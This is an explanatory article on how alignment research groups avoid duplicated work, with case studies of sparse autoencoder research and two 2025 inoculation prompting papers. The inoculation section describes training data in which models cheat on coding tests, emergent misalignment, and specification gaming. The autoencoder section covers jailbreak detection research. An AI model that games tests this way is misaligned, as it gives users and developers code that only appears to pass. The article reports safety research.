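# How Alignment Research Groups Try to Avoid Duplicating Each Other's Work

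## Why alignment groups repeat each other's work

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Companies, charities, universities and governments all pay for it, and no central body assigns topics, so two teams sometimes run much the same experiment in the same few months without knowing about each other. Researchers try to prevent this by posting unfinished results, sharing software, publishing the questions they intend to work on, and writing to each other privately.

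### Who does the research

The best-known alignment groups are inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside researchers, meaning anyone who does alignment research without working for one of these labs, are a varied group. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study based on a large collection of AI safety papers, draws on the output of 35 organisations. These include Anthropic and Meta, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

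Mentorship programmes, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few weeks or months, also produce many small projects. For example, SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and MATS gave its summer 2024 participants a ten-week research phase.

Many of the groups are tiny. Thomas and Eli's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) describes two dozen approaches, several of which had fewer than five people working on them. One, a scheme for getting a model to reason in ordinary language so that people can oversee the reasoning, was roughly one person's project for a summer, and Thomas and Eli note that others were working on the same approach. In large labs, the difficulty is keeping track of many teams. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic alone, and a researcher on one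 may well not follow what the other twelve are doing.

### Why they do not know about each other

The rest of the field hears about a team's work months after it began, because the team runs its experiments, checks them and writes them up before posting a paper. Formal peer review adds more months. A ten-week mentorship project can start and finish while a team elsewhere is still drafting its paper on the same question, and neither team could have found anything public about the other's work.

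Much alignment work is never made public. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, started from the observation that many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices. Arb Research's review used only public material, so it left out what it calls "gdoc samizdat", Google Docs that researchers pass around among themselves. Gavin, who compiled a similar index of research in 2023, guessed that not going to parties had left the index a couple of months behind, which is most of the length of a MATS project.

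The labs also keep some of their safety results internal, so an outsider can search everything in print and still miss the relevant work.

Meetings help the people who attend them. In July 2026, FAR.AI's workshop in Seoul brought together nearly 200 people from labs, academia, government and safety organisations, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). A student starting a project in another city that week would have needed an attendee who knew about the project to pass on news of related work.

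### Duplication, rediscovery and replication

Duplication means that two or more groups do substantially the same research without intending to. In 2025, for instance, separate groups published papers on inoculation prompting, the technique of requesting an unwanted behaviour in training prompts so that the model learns to do it less in normal use. Arb Research lists these papers side by side.

Rediscovery happens when a group duplicates a result that another group already had but had not published. *How common is independent discovery?*, a research review from New Things Under the Sun, describes a clear example from patents. The US patent office once kept applications private until it granted them, and inventors filed claims that overlapped with applications they could not see.

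Replication means repeating a known result on purpose to check it. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reproduces and extends emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated settings. The team did the work in the final project week of ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers.

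The type of repetition affects who can prevent it. When two unfinished projects overlap, either group can warn the other. When one group rediscovers another's unpublished result, only the group that already has the result knows there is anything to warn about. Replication needs no warning because the second group knows what it is repeating.

Duplication can also be useful. If a second team reaches the same answer without knowing the first team's result, that is fairly strong evidence for the answer, arguably stronger than a deliberate replication, because nobody was trying to reach an expected result. But the two teams' models, data and measurements will differ in unplanned ways, so if their answers disagree, it can be hard to say why.

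### What a coordination practice has to do

Every practice meant to prevent duplication aims to tell the people who can change a project about an overlap early enough for them to act. The information also has to be specific. Knowing another group's model, method and question is usually enough for a researcher to tell whether two projects overlap, whereas hearing only that the group "works on interpretability" (the study of what goes on inside a model) is almost no help.

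Once two groups know that their work overlaps, they have four options. They can merge and write one paper, which works best before either has built much of its own. They can divide the work, for example with one group taking the small models and the other the large ones. One of them can stop. Or both can continue, either because an independent check is worth having or because the projects turn out to differ. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, are a small example of continuing. While they were still revising their exchange, another writer's post and the argument around it covered some of the same ground. They noted that they had been "a bit scooped" and published anyway, on the grounds that their central question was different and some of their points were new.

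Telling people about a project early has drawbacks, and the one researchers discuss most is the risk of being scooped, which means another group publishes the same result first. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) collects recent accounts from mathematicians. In one, a lab showed work in progress to a visiting graduate student, who later privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent had been scooped by a group using AI and expected to share ongoing work less openly. These are individual accounts from mathematics and do not establish how alignment researchers behave. But the same worry applies in any field where an AI system can turn an overheard idea into a finished result within days.

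Early posting can also protect against scooping. In *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), an interview study of why computing researchers post papers before peer review, one participant described a preprint as a way to time-stamp an idea. So groups are exposed mostly before they post, when they have shown an idea to a few people but have no dated record of it. A warning would also help most during that period.

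Sharing work early has other drawbacks that get less attention. Unfinished work contains more mistakes, and a newcomer whose first public result turns out to be wrong may find it harder to get a job. Thomas and Eli expected errors in their overview and published it partly so that readers would correct them. That approach suits a summary of other people's work better than an experiment that others may build on. Early sharing can also draw too many people into one topic. In 2023, Gavin suspected, with low confidence, that this had already happened in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. Gavin also considered it an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects. A public list of such projects makes a topic easy to join, and some of the people who join will pick the same project.

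### How much an early warning saves

The value of a warning depends heavily on when it arrives. The formula and numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates from data. Suppose a second group has a project of *T* weeks and learns in week *t* that another group is doing the same thing. It has *T* − *t* weeks of work left. A share *r* of that remaining work would still be useful as an independent check, so the share 1 − *r* would go to waste. Coordinating with the other group costs *c* weeks. The saving, in weeks, is

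(*T* − *t*)(1 − *r*) − *c*

In a 20-week project with *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 2, a group that learns of the overlap in week 4 has 16 weeks left, of which 9.6 would be wasted. Coordinating takes two weeks, so it saves a net 7.6 weeks. If the group learns in week 18, only 1.2 weeks of waste remain to avoid, so coordinating would lose the group 0.8 weeks. It would do better to finish and cite the other paper.

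The break-even point is at *t* = *T* − *c*/(1 − *r*), which here is a little before week 17. For a ten-week project with the same *r* and *c*, it is before week 7, and a warning in week 4 saves only 1.6 weeks. Short projects are hard to coordinate because most of the time in which a warning would help has passed before anyone has something to show.

The share *r* deserves as much thought as the timing. Suppose the first group's result is surprising and rests on a single model, so that 90% of the second group's remaining work would be a useful check. Then even a warning in week 4 takes more work than it saves (16 × 0.1 − 2 = −0.4), and the second group should carry on. The formula leaves out, among other things, any benefit to the first group and any harm from scooping.

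### How common duplication is

Nobody appears to have counted how often alignment groups duplicate each other's work. Proposals for more sharing tend to assume that duplication is a problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), for example, lists avoiding redundant work as one benefit of labs exchanging alignment methods and evaluation metrics. The public project lists could be used to count duplicates, but Garg's recent analysis of four of them, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorts projects by research theme, and two projects on the same theme may have very little in common.

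The closest figure comes from AI research as a whole. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) examined 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Huang looked for papers from around the same time that occupy nearly the same position in the citations that follow them, and found 162 candidate pairs, only 4 of them on the same topic. Huang puts the prevalence of simultaneous discovery at 0.20%, lower than in physics.

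That figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of duplicated effort. A group that drops its project after hearing of a rival publishes nothing. Two groups that merge publish one paper, and a group that changes its question at the last minute publishes a paper that looks original. Huang could match only 77% of the submissions to the citation database, and the rest were mostly rejected papers that were never posted elsewhere. These would include a paper from a team that was beaten to publication, rejected for lack of novelty, and gave up.

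*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its method can detect duplication only when both papers exist. The study flagged 18,417 papers as possible simultaneous discoveries and examined 80 of them by hand, each with more than 300 citations. In 34, the authors themselves pointed to an independent counterpart, and in one case they remarked that they had recently become aware of similar work. In another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, so similarity in the citation record can also overstate duplication.

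Other sciences have better data on how often researchers are scooped. New Things Under the Sun reports a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, 63% of whom had been scooped at least once. About 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project if they were halfway through on average. Over forty projects, that risk gives roughly a 64% chance of being scooped at least once, which is consistent with the 63% in the survey. The rate was similar in structural biology, at 2.9% of proteins. Researchers in that field deposit finished protein structures in a shared database that keeps them confidential until publication, so a later study could identify cases where two teams had been working on the same protein, but alignment research has no equivalent database.

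If the alignment rate were also 2.5%, the 7.6 weeks in the example above would become an expected saving of about one working day per project. A practice that every project has to follow would then need to take very little time, such as writing a short post or adding a line to a list. The true rate is probably higher, though how much higher is a guess. New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big, and alignment groups often choose topics because someone prominent has called them important.

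Some evidence suggests that secrecy does not always lead to rediscovery. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, citations across the divide fell by 85% and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. Labs and outside researchers are much less isolated from each other. Outsiders read the labs' papers and experiment on their models, so both groups have similar starting points and rediscovery is more likely than the wartime case suggests.

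Patents provide the closest thing to a test of earlier disclosure. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of when it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%. Most of the overlap remained, so a lack of public information explained only a small part of it. But 18 months is a long wait, so the result is weak evidence about what a warning in the first few weeks of a project could do.

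## Sparse autoencoders: an early post and the teams that followed it

Interpretability researchers learned of one new method early because the team developing it published before finishing. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* appeared in December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the alignment company Conjecture, had the method working on artificial data but not yet convincingly on a language model. By October 2023, two teams, one of them at Anthropic, had applied it to language models with much better results.

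### Superposition and how the method works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, one from each neuron. To understand what the model is computing, researchers need to find out what those numbers represent. This is hard to do by studying one neuron at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an Anthropic paper, describes a neuron that responds to Korean text, academic citations and HTTP requests, among other things.

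The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons may have to represent thousands of features, meaning properties of the text such as "this is Hebrew" or "this is inside brackets". There are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so each feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, but only a few features are active at any moment, so the interference does the model little harm. Anthropic researchers explored this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. They suggested either training models without superposition or recovering the directions from an ordinary model with dictionary learning, an established family of methods for splitting data into a few components drawn from a large set.

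If the directions were known, an activation could be read as a list of features and their amounts. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a plain-language companion to the Conjecture report, gives the example of a model that writes "prince" because its activations contain two units of a royal feature, half a unit of a male feature and three units of a young feature.

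A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Researchers run the language model over a large amount of text and save the layer's activations. Each one is a vector *x*.
2. The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. This gives a list of feature strengths *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₘ, usually longer than *x* itself.
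3. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds everything up, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following loss small:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + … + |*c*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a weight, *α*. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

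A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. If the first direction is (1, 0), then the activation (2, 0) is two units of the first feature. It is also three units of the first feature plus one unit of each of the others. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2*α* for the first and 5*α* for the second, so training favours the description with one active feature.

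### The December 2022 report

Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so Conjecture's team first tested the method on artificial activations. As features, they drew random directions, twice as many as the data had dimensions. They made each data point by adding up a few features in random amounts, and gave the autoencoder only these sums. To imitate real text, they made some features much more common than others and some likely to occur together.

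To measure success, they took each true feature, found the learned direction most similar to it, and averaged these best matches. They called the result mean max cosine similarity. For *n* true features *g* and learned directions *f*, it is

MMCS = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*g*</sub> max<sub>*f*</sub> cos(*g*, *f*)

A score of 1 means the autoencoder found every true feature. With *α* between about 0.03 and 0.3, it found almost all of them, even when the dictionary (the set of learned directions) was up to eight times larger than necessary. This surprised the team, who had thought such a simple network might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. A couple of other researchers working on the problem had not expected it to succeed either.

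With a real model there are no true features to compare against, so the team looked for indirect signs of good settings. One was dictionary entries that never activate, which should appear once the dictionary is too large. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. These signs worked on the artificial data. On a small six-layer language model, however, even the largest dictionaries had no inactive entries, and dictionaries of different sizes learned different features. The team took this as very weak evidence that the model, whose activations were 256 numbers wide, had more than 100,000 features. They warned that extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it.

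They posted at this stage to tell other researchers that no elaborate method was needed, and to get early feedback. They left out the code because preparing it would have delayed the post.

The first person they thanked for comments was Trenton Bricken, who had recently found that a related type of autoencoder learns sparse features. Ten months later he was the first-named author of Anthropic's paper. So at least one person who later did overlapping work had probably seen the result before it was public.

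### Replications, then two papers

*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of ten slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, followed at the end of April 2023. It describes work done mainly in January and February, so even a short update took about two months to appear. They had switched to a tiny model with activations 16 numbers wide, and its results now looked much more like those from artificial data. They suspected that the earlier autoencoders had not trained for long enough. They tentatively estimated that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". Others still mixed unrelated things, such as equations and words about the brain.

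Sharkey and colleagues ended their post with a list of next steps, including larger models, automated labelling, and a test of whether the features were easier to understand than neurons or random directions. An outside team started on that list within weeks. On 2 June it posted *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, with new code that anyone could use, because the original code was proprietary. Sharkey had answered the team's questions. According to the post, Bricken, by then at Anthropic, and another researcher, Adam Shai, had already replicated the result.

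At least three people or teams had therefore repeated the same artificial-data experiment within six months. Releasing the original code would have saved them some programming. But people who rerun the original code tend to reproduce its mistakes, and the outside team later found a mistake in it.

The outside team kept posting interim results over the summer, first on small transformers and then on automated labelling. Its paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came out in September, with Sharkey as supervisor and last author. Anthropic published its own paper on 4 October.

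| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | A one-layer model trained for the study |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to | The 512 neurons of the MLP, the part of the layer that transforms each position separately |
| Data for training the autoencoders | 5–50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
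| Dictionary size | Twice the width of the activations in the main comparison | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons, with most analysis at 8 times (4,096 features) |
| Effect of using the reconstruction in place of the real activations | Perplexity rose from 25 to 40 in one tested layer | 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction survived |
| Main evidence that features are interpretable | Automated scores beat those of neurons and other methods in early layers | A blinded rater gave features a median of 12 out of 14, and neurons 0 |

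Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a rise from 25 to 40 means the model has become substantially worse at predicting text. Anthropic's 79% comes from a different measure on a different model, so it cannot be compared directly with the perplexity result. With 131,072 features instead of 4,096, Anthropic's figure rose to 94.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues scored features automatically by having GPT-4 describe each feature from examples and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict where else the feature would activate. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so individual descriptions were often poor, but the average was well above the alternatives in early layers. By layer 4 of the small model, an older statistical method did about as well, and in the last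 layer there was hardly any improvement.

The outside team also tested whether the features affect what the model does. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to…", which the model should complete with "Bob". Editing a small number of sparse features changed the answer more efficiently than editing the components found by a standard method. Anthropic trained a second model from a different random start and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that many of the features are not just accidents of one training run.

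Each team had something the other lacked. Cunningham and colleagues had trouble with MLP activations because so many dictionary entries stopped activating during training. In a dictionary twice as large as the layer, fewer than half might remain active enough to score. They were still looking for a fix when they published. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a fix. They periodically checked for inactive entries and reset them to match data that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Cunningham and colleagues had evidence from models with more than one layer, which Anthropic cited as a reason to expect the method to scale.

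### What the teams knew about each other

Anthropic's researchers called the outside work a "parallel investigation" by colleagues and welcomed the corroborating findings. They credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was trying several approaches. Anthropic had first spent considerable time on training models without superposition, but dropped the idea after finding that neurons in such models could still respond to unrelated things. Bricken argued for sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and was the first to implement them there.

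Three days after Anthropic published, a member of the outside team posted a comparison of the two papers. The writer believed that both teams had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work, and considered the overlap a form of replication. The writer did not know how directly Conjecture's post had influenced Anthropic.

The surprise cannot have come very late. The outside team knew in June that Bricken had replicated the toy result, and in its September paper it thanked Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's core authors, for feedback on earlier versions. Anthropic's team thanked four of the five outside authors in its own paper, which also includes a replication by Neel Nanda, then working outside Anthropic, who had trained autoencoders on a different one-layer model. So some people on each side were discussing results before publication, but they did not merge the projects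 or, as far as their papers show, agree to divide the work.

### What the early post achieved

Conjecture's post did not prevent duplication. Two teams, one at Anthropic and one outside it, spent much of 2023 training the same kind of network on language-model activations and checking whether the features made sense. The post probably caused a good part of the overlap, since the outside team says it motivated their project. Anthropic had already named dictionary learning as a promising approach and might well have reached the same result on its own.

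After both papers were out, Sharkey reviewed Conjecture's post and guessed that it had advanced the field by between 0.1 and 4 months. Sharkey also thought that two teams exploring complementary directions partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, which some people had criticised. Sharkey was an author judging their own work, but the directions were complementary, because the teams studied different models and different kinds of activations. The repeated work also took little computing power, as a single training run in the outside project took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

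The two papers' agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent discoveries would have been. Both teams started from the same idea, used text from the same public dataset and relied partly on the same style of automated scoring. A fault in any of these could have affected both.

A good automated interpretability score turned out to be poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing, yet its features got scores similar to those of the real model's features. The random models' features also tended to respond to just one or a few word fragments. In a related check in 2023, Anthropic shuffled its model's weights and found many features that responded to a single word or word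 fragment. Its researchers could not make much sense of the rest. The Bristol results do not show that real models lack meaningful features.

Sharkey's review lists several drawbacks of having posted early. One was a mistake in the L1 penalty, which the team had divided by the number of dictionary entries. Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each active feature. This made good settings harder to find, and it probably partly explains why larger dictionaries needed a larger *α* in the report. As Sharkey remembered it, Logan Smith of the outside team found the error while working on the September paper. Sharkey also regretted the weak language-model results, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

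The estimate of 100,000 features did more harm than either. Researchers deciding whether the method could ever be affordable would have cared about that number. The team had surrounded it with warnings, but Sharkey had the impression that many readers took it too seriously, and later thought it would have been better to leave out the number or the language-model results. For activations 256 numbers wide, the estimate implies about 390 features per dimension. By the same calculation, the tiny model in the April update had between 32 and 64. The models are too different for this to correct the first estimate, but it shows how unstable that estimate was.

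The post also gave the work a clear date. A later reviewer on the forum described the outside work as a reproduction of Anthropic's, but withdrew the description when someone pointed out the order of publication. More than twenty later forum posts link to the report, including ones that apply the method to a speech-recognition model and to a model that plays Othello. Researchers still cite it in formal papers, including *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). The outside team's peer-reviewed paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a conference much later than the post.

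### Google DeepMind's updates and the 2025 negative results

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team began publishing its own unfinished work. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* collects short write-ups that had not met the team's standard for a paper. In the accompanying summary, the team said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired the format and that it was including replications and negative results.

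The team got mixed results from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. A single "anger" feature made GPT-2 XL write angry text more effectively than an existing steering vector did. But when the team picked out the obviously relevant features from a vector meant to make the model talk about weddings, they worked much worse than the original vector. The team also wrote that it was uncertain how useful sparse autoencoders would be for safety.

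The L1 penalty makes features come out too weak, a flaw that Sharkey's review describes and that Google DeepMind's researchers also worked on. If a feature's true strength is 2 and *α* is 1, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + *c*, which is smallest at *c* = 1.5. Sharkey mentioned that people had already seen this effect and discussed it in private correspondence. One reader of the review had thought the L1 penalty was exactly right for the purpose, but changed their mind after working out the example. Google DeepMind's later designs, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, decide which features are active in other ways.

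By 2025 the team had a more basic doubt, and in a post on negative results Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users who want a model to do something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected the probe to do better on data similar to its training data, so the main test used new datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from training. They thought a classifier using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in these cases.

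The linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. A classifier using a single sparse feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

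The autoencoders did help in one respect, by revealing that only the harmless prompts contained questions. A classifier could therefore have identified those prompts by their question marks alone. The researchers fixed the data before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well.

In the discussion under the post, Sam Marks, who had earlier used sparse features to remove gender bias from a classifier, argued that the experiment could not show that the decomposition had failed, because even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe at this task. Nanda, by then on the Google DeepMind team, replied that the team had changed direction because of several disappointing results, and that good uses should have been easier to find if the method worked as well as people had hoped. Both points seem right. The experiment is strong evidence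 against using sparse autoencoders to detect a known concept when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence about finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Who else reached the same conclusion

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They found no consistent advantage for sparse features across 113 classification datasets, even in conditions that should favour them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they were misled several times by promising early results that disappeared once they built a stronger baseline. For instance, when they combined information from a whole text, the sparse method did better than the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text.

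This confirmation of Google DeepMind's result was not independent. Kantamneni and Engels did the work in Nanda's group at the MATS mentorship programme, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan are co-authors. The main experiments used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released.

Smith and colleagues also cite results from outside their team. Apollo Research found that linear probes beat sparse features at detecting deception, and other researchers got disappointing results when they used sparse features to steer models or make them forget information. The Bristol study of random models was also separate, though it tested how features are scored, not how useful they are. Anthropic researchers, however, found that sparse features were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

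Releasing results earlier would have saved some of these groups very little work. Most of them were working on different tasks at about the same time, and no one could have predicted from a failure at detecting harmful requests whether steering would fail. Kantamneni's co-authors also already included two Google DeepMind researchers. People designing new kinds of autoencoder had more to gain, because Kantamneni and Engels found no statistically significant improvement from newer designs on these tasks. Partial results could also have misled them. The final results were considerably more negative than the interim ones Kantamneni and Engels had posted a few months before the paper.

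Google DeepMind's researchers did not think their results would make a good paper, and the results might have stayed internal if the team had held them to that standard. A MATS researcher from 2023 described a similar problem in the same discussion. The researcher's group had compared simple methods for finding directions in a model and found that subtracting the average activation of one class of examples from that of another worked very well for both classification and steering. The group wrote a forum post about it, but in formal publications the results appeared only as one figure in someone else's paper, and the researcher regretted not doing more with them.

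### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers have continued to work on sparse autoencoders, but with more modest claims. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from people testing different things. An autoencoder may recover the right directions, produce features that people can describe, reveal how a model computes its answer, or improve performance on a task, but success at one does not guarantee success at another. In one example from the review, editing an activation changed a model's answer through a route the model did not normally use, so the edit worked but the explanation it suggested was wrong.

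In 2022, Conjecture's team had difficulty choosing settings without knowing the true features, and that difficulty remains. In one recent experiment on artificial data, researchers fixed the number of features that could be active at once. The autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the true features when that number was 20, but only 23.4% when it was 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real model in advance.

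Simple methods also remain hard to beat. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 test of steering a model towards a chosen language. Subtracting average activations scored 84.5, and the version based on sparse features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, which may account for some of the gap. The MATS group had also found in 2023 that subtracting average activations worked well.

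## Inoculation prompting: groups that found each other late

Two groups developed inoculation prompting separately in 2025 and learned of each other too late to merge their projects. They released their papers together that October. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did their work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit research group. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did theirs in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with advisers from Anthropic and Redwood Research. Both titles begin with *Inoculation Prompting* because the groups had agreed on a name for the technique.

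### How the technique works

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to program, but all the example answers cheat. One problem in Wichers and colleagues' data asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and its only test checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The example answer is a function that returns 2 whatever the input, which passes the test but is useless. A model trained on many such answers learns to cheat in the same way. When a new problem asks for the first item of each list, the model copies the result that the test expects.

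Inoculation prompting changes the requests in the training data but keeps the bad answers. The researchers add an instruction to every training problem to write code that will "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs". They train the model as before, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The model now tends to write code that picks out the first item of any list.

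Both groups explain this in much the same way. If the instruction already makes the model cheat, the cheating answers don't surprise it and training has little reason to make it cheat more in general. It can still learn other things from those answers, such as correct Python syntax. Wichers and colleagues also sketch the idea as a formula. In simplified notation, *H* is the rate of misbehaviour that training pushes the model towards, *h* is the rate at which the untrained model misbehaves when it reads the instruction, and *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Misbehaviour on ordinary prompts then changes by

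*k*(*H* − *h*)

In a made-up example, every training answer cheats (*H* = 1), the instruction alone makes the model cheat 80% of the time (*h* = 0.8), and half the change from training carries over to ordinary prompts (*k* = 0.5). Cheating on ordinary prompts then rises by 10 percentage points. Without the instruction, a model that never cheated before would end up cheating 100% of the time, because it would see the same kind of prompt in training and in use.

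An irrelevant instruction, such as to use lowercase letters, would give *h* = 0 and a rise of 50 points. Under this formula, almost any change of prompt holds back some learning, including learning the developer wants. This effect became important in later work.

The formula also suggests choosing the instruction that makes the model misbehave most before training. In four of Wichers and colleagues' tests, the correlation between this measure and how well the instruction worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule failed for one model, Qwen 2 7B, which had no prior training in following instructions. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, but several worked anyway.

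### What each group tested

Tan and colleagues mostly wanted to know which of several traits a model would pick up. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. In another test, they trained it on a mixture of Spanish and French answers. With no added instruction, it answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, it reliably answered in French.

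They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated settings. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it for three training sets: insecure code, answers that game a stated scoring rule, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music.

Wichers and colleagues focused on whether the model would still learn the useful skill. With two of their four instructions, Qwen 2 became better at solving problems properly even though its training data was entirely cheating code. They also trained models on restaurant reviews with a misleading cue, maths conversations in which the user was always right, and persuasive but toxic Reddit replies.

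| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1, with some repeats on GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen2.5 models | Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B |
| Where the instruction goes | The system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour | The user's message |
| Behaviour to prevent | One of two languages or styles, emergent misalignment, hidden triggers, traits passed on through unrelated data | Cheating on tests, relying on a misleading cue, agreeing with wrong answers, toxic replies |
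| Behaviour to keep | The other language or style, or the narrow task | Coding, rating reviews, maths, persuasion |
| Irrelevant instructions | Did not prevent misalignment from insecure code | Worked much less well than relevant ones |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No |

The two groups duplicated the idea but hardly any of the experiments. Both used training data that rewards cheating, but Tan and colleagues measured whether the model became broadly misaligned, while Wichers and colleagues measured whether it cheated on new coding problems.

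Both groups also found that small changes in wording could have a large effect. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code test, instructions that mentioned "malice" worked better than ones that only mentioned being "evil". In Wichers and colleagues' maths test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Two separate findings are good evidence that the technique is sensitive to wording.

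### Earlier hints and a third paper

The main clue had been public since February 2025, when Betley, Tan and colleagues published the original paper on emergent misalignment. It included a version of the insecure-code data in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes, and models trained on that version did not seem to become misaligned. Tan and Niels Warncke worked on both that paper and the later one from the Center on Long-Term Risk, so their group knew this result firsthand. Wichers and colleagues also cite it.

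In the same month as the two papers, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues published a related method for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Their method, which they called recontextualisation, uses one prompt when the model writes an answer and a different prompt when training updates the model on that answer. It reduced specification gaming, which is getting a high score without doing what the developer intended. Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers co-wrote both this paper and the one from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it does not count as a third independent discovery.

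### How the groups handled the overlap

According to a footnote in the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting* (2025), the groups discovered the overlap too late for merging to make sense, but early enough to agree on a name and release the papers together. Tan's group had proposed the name. The footnote's writer thanks everyone involved for caring more about the work's impact than about personal credit, and says this made coordination smooth.

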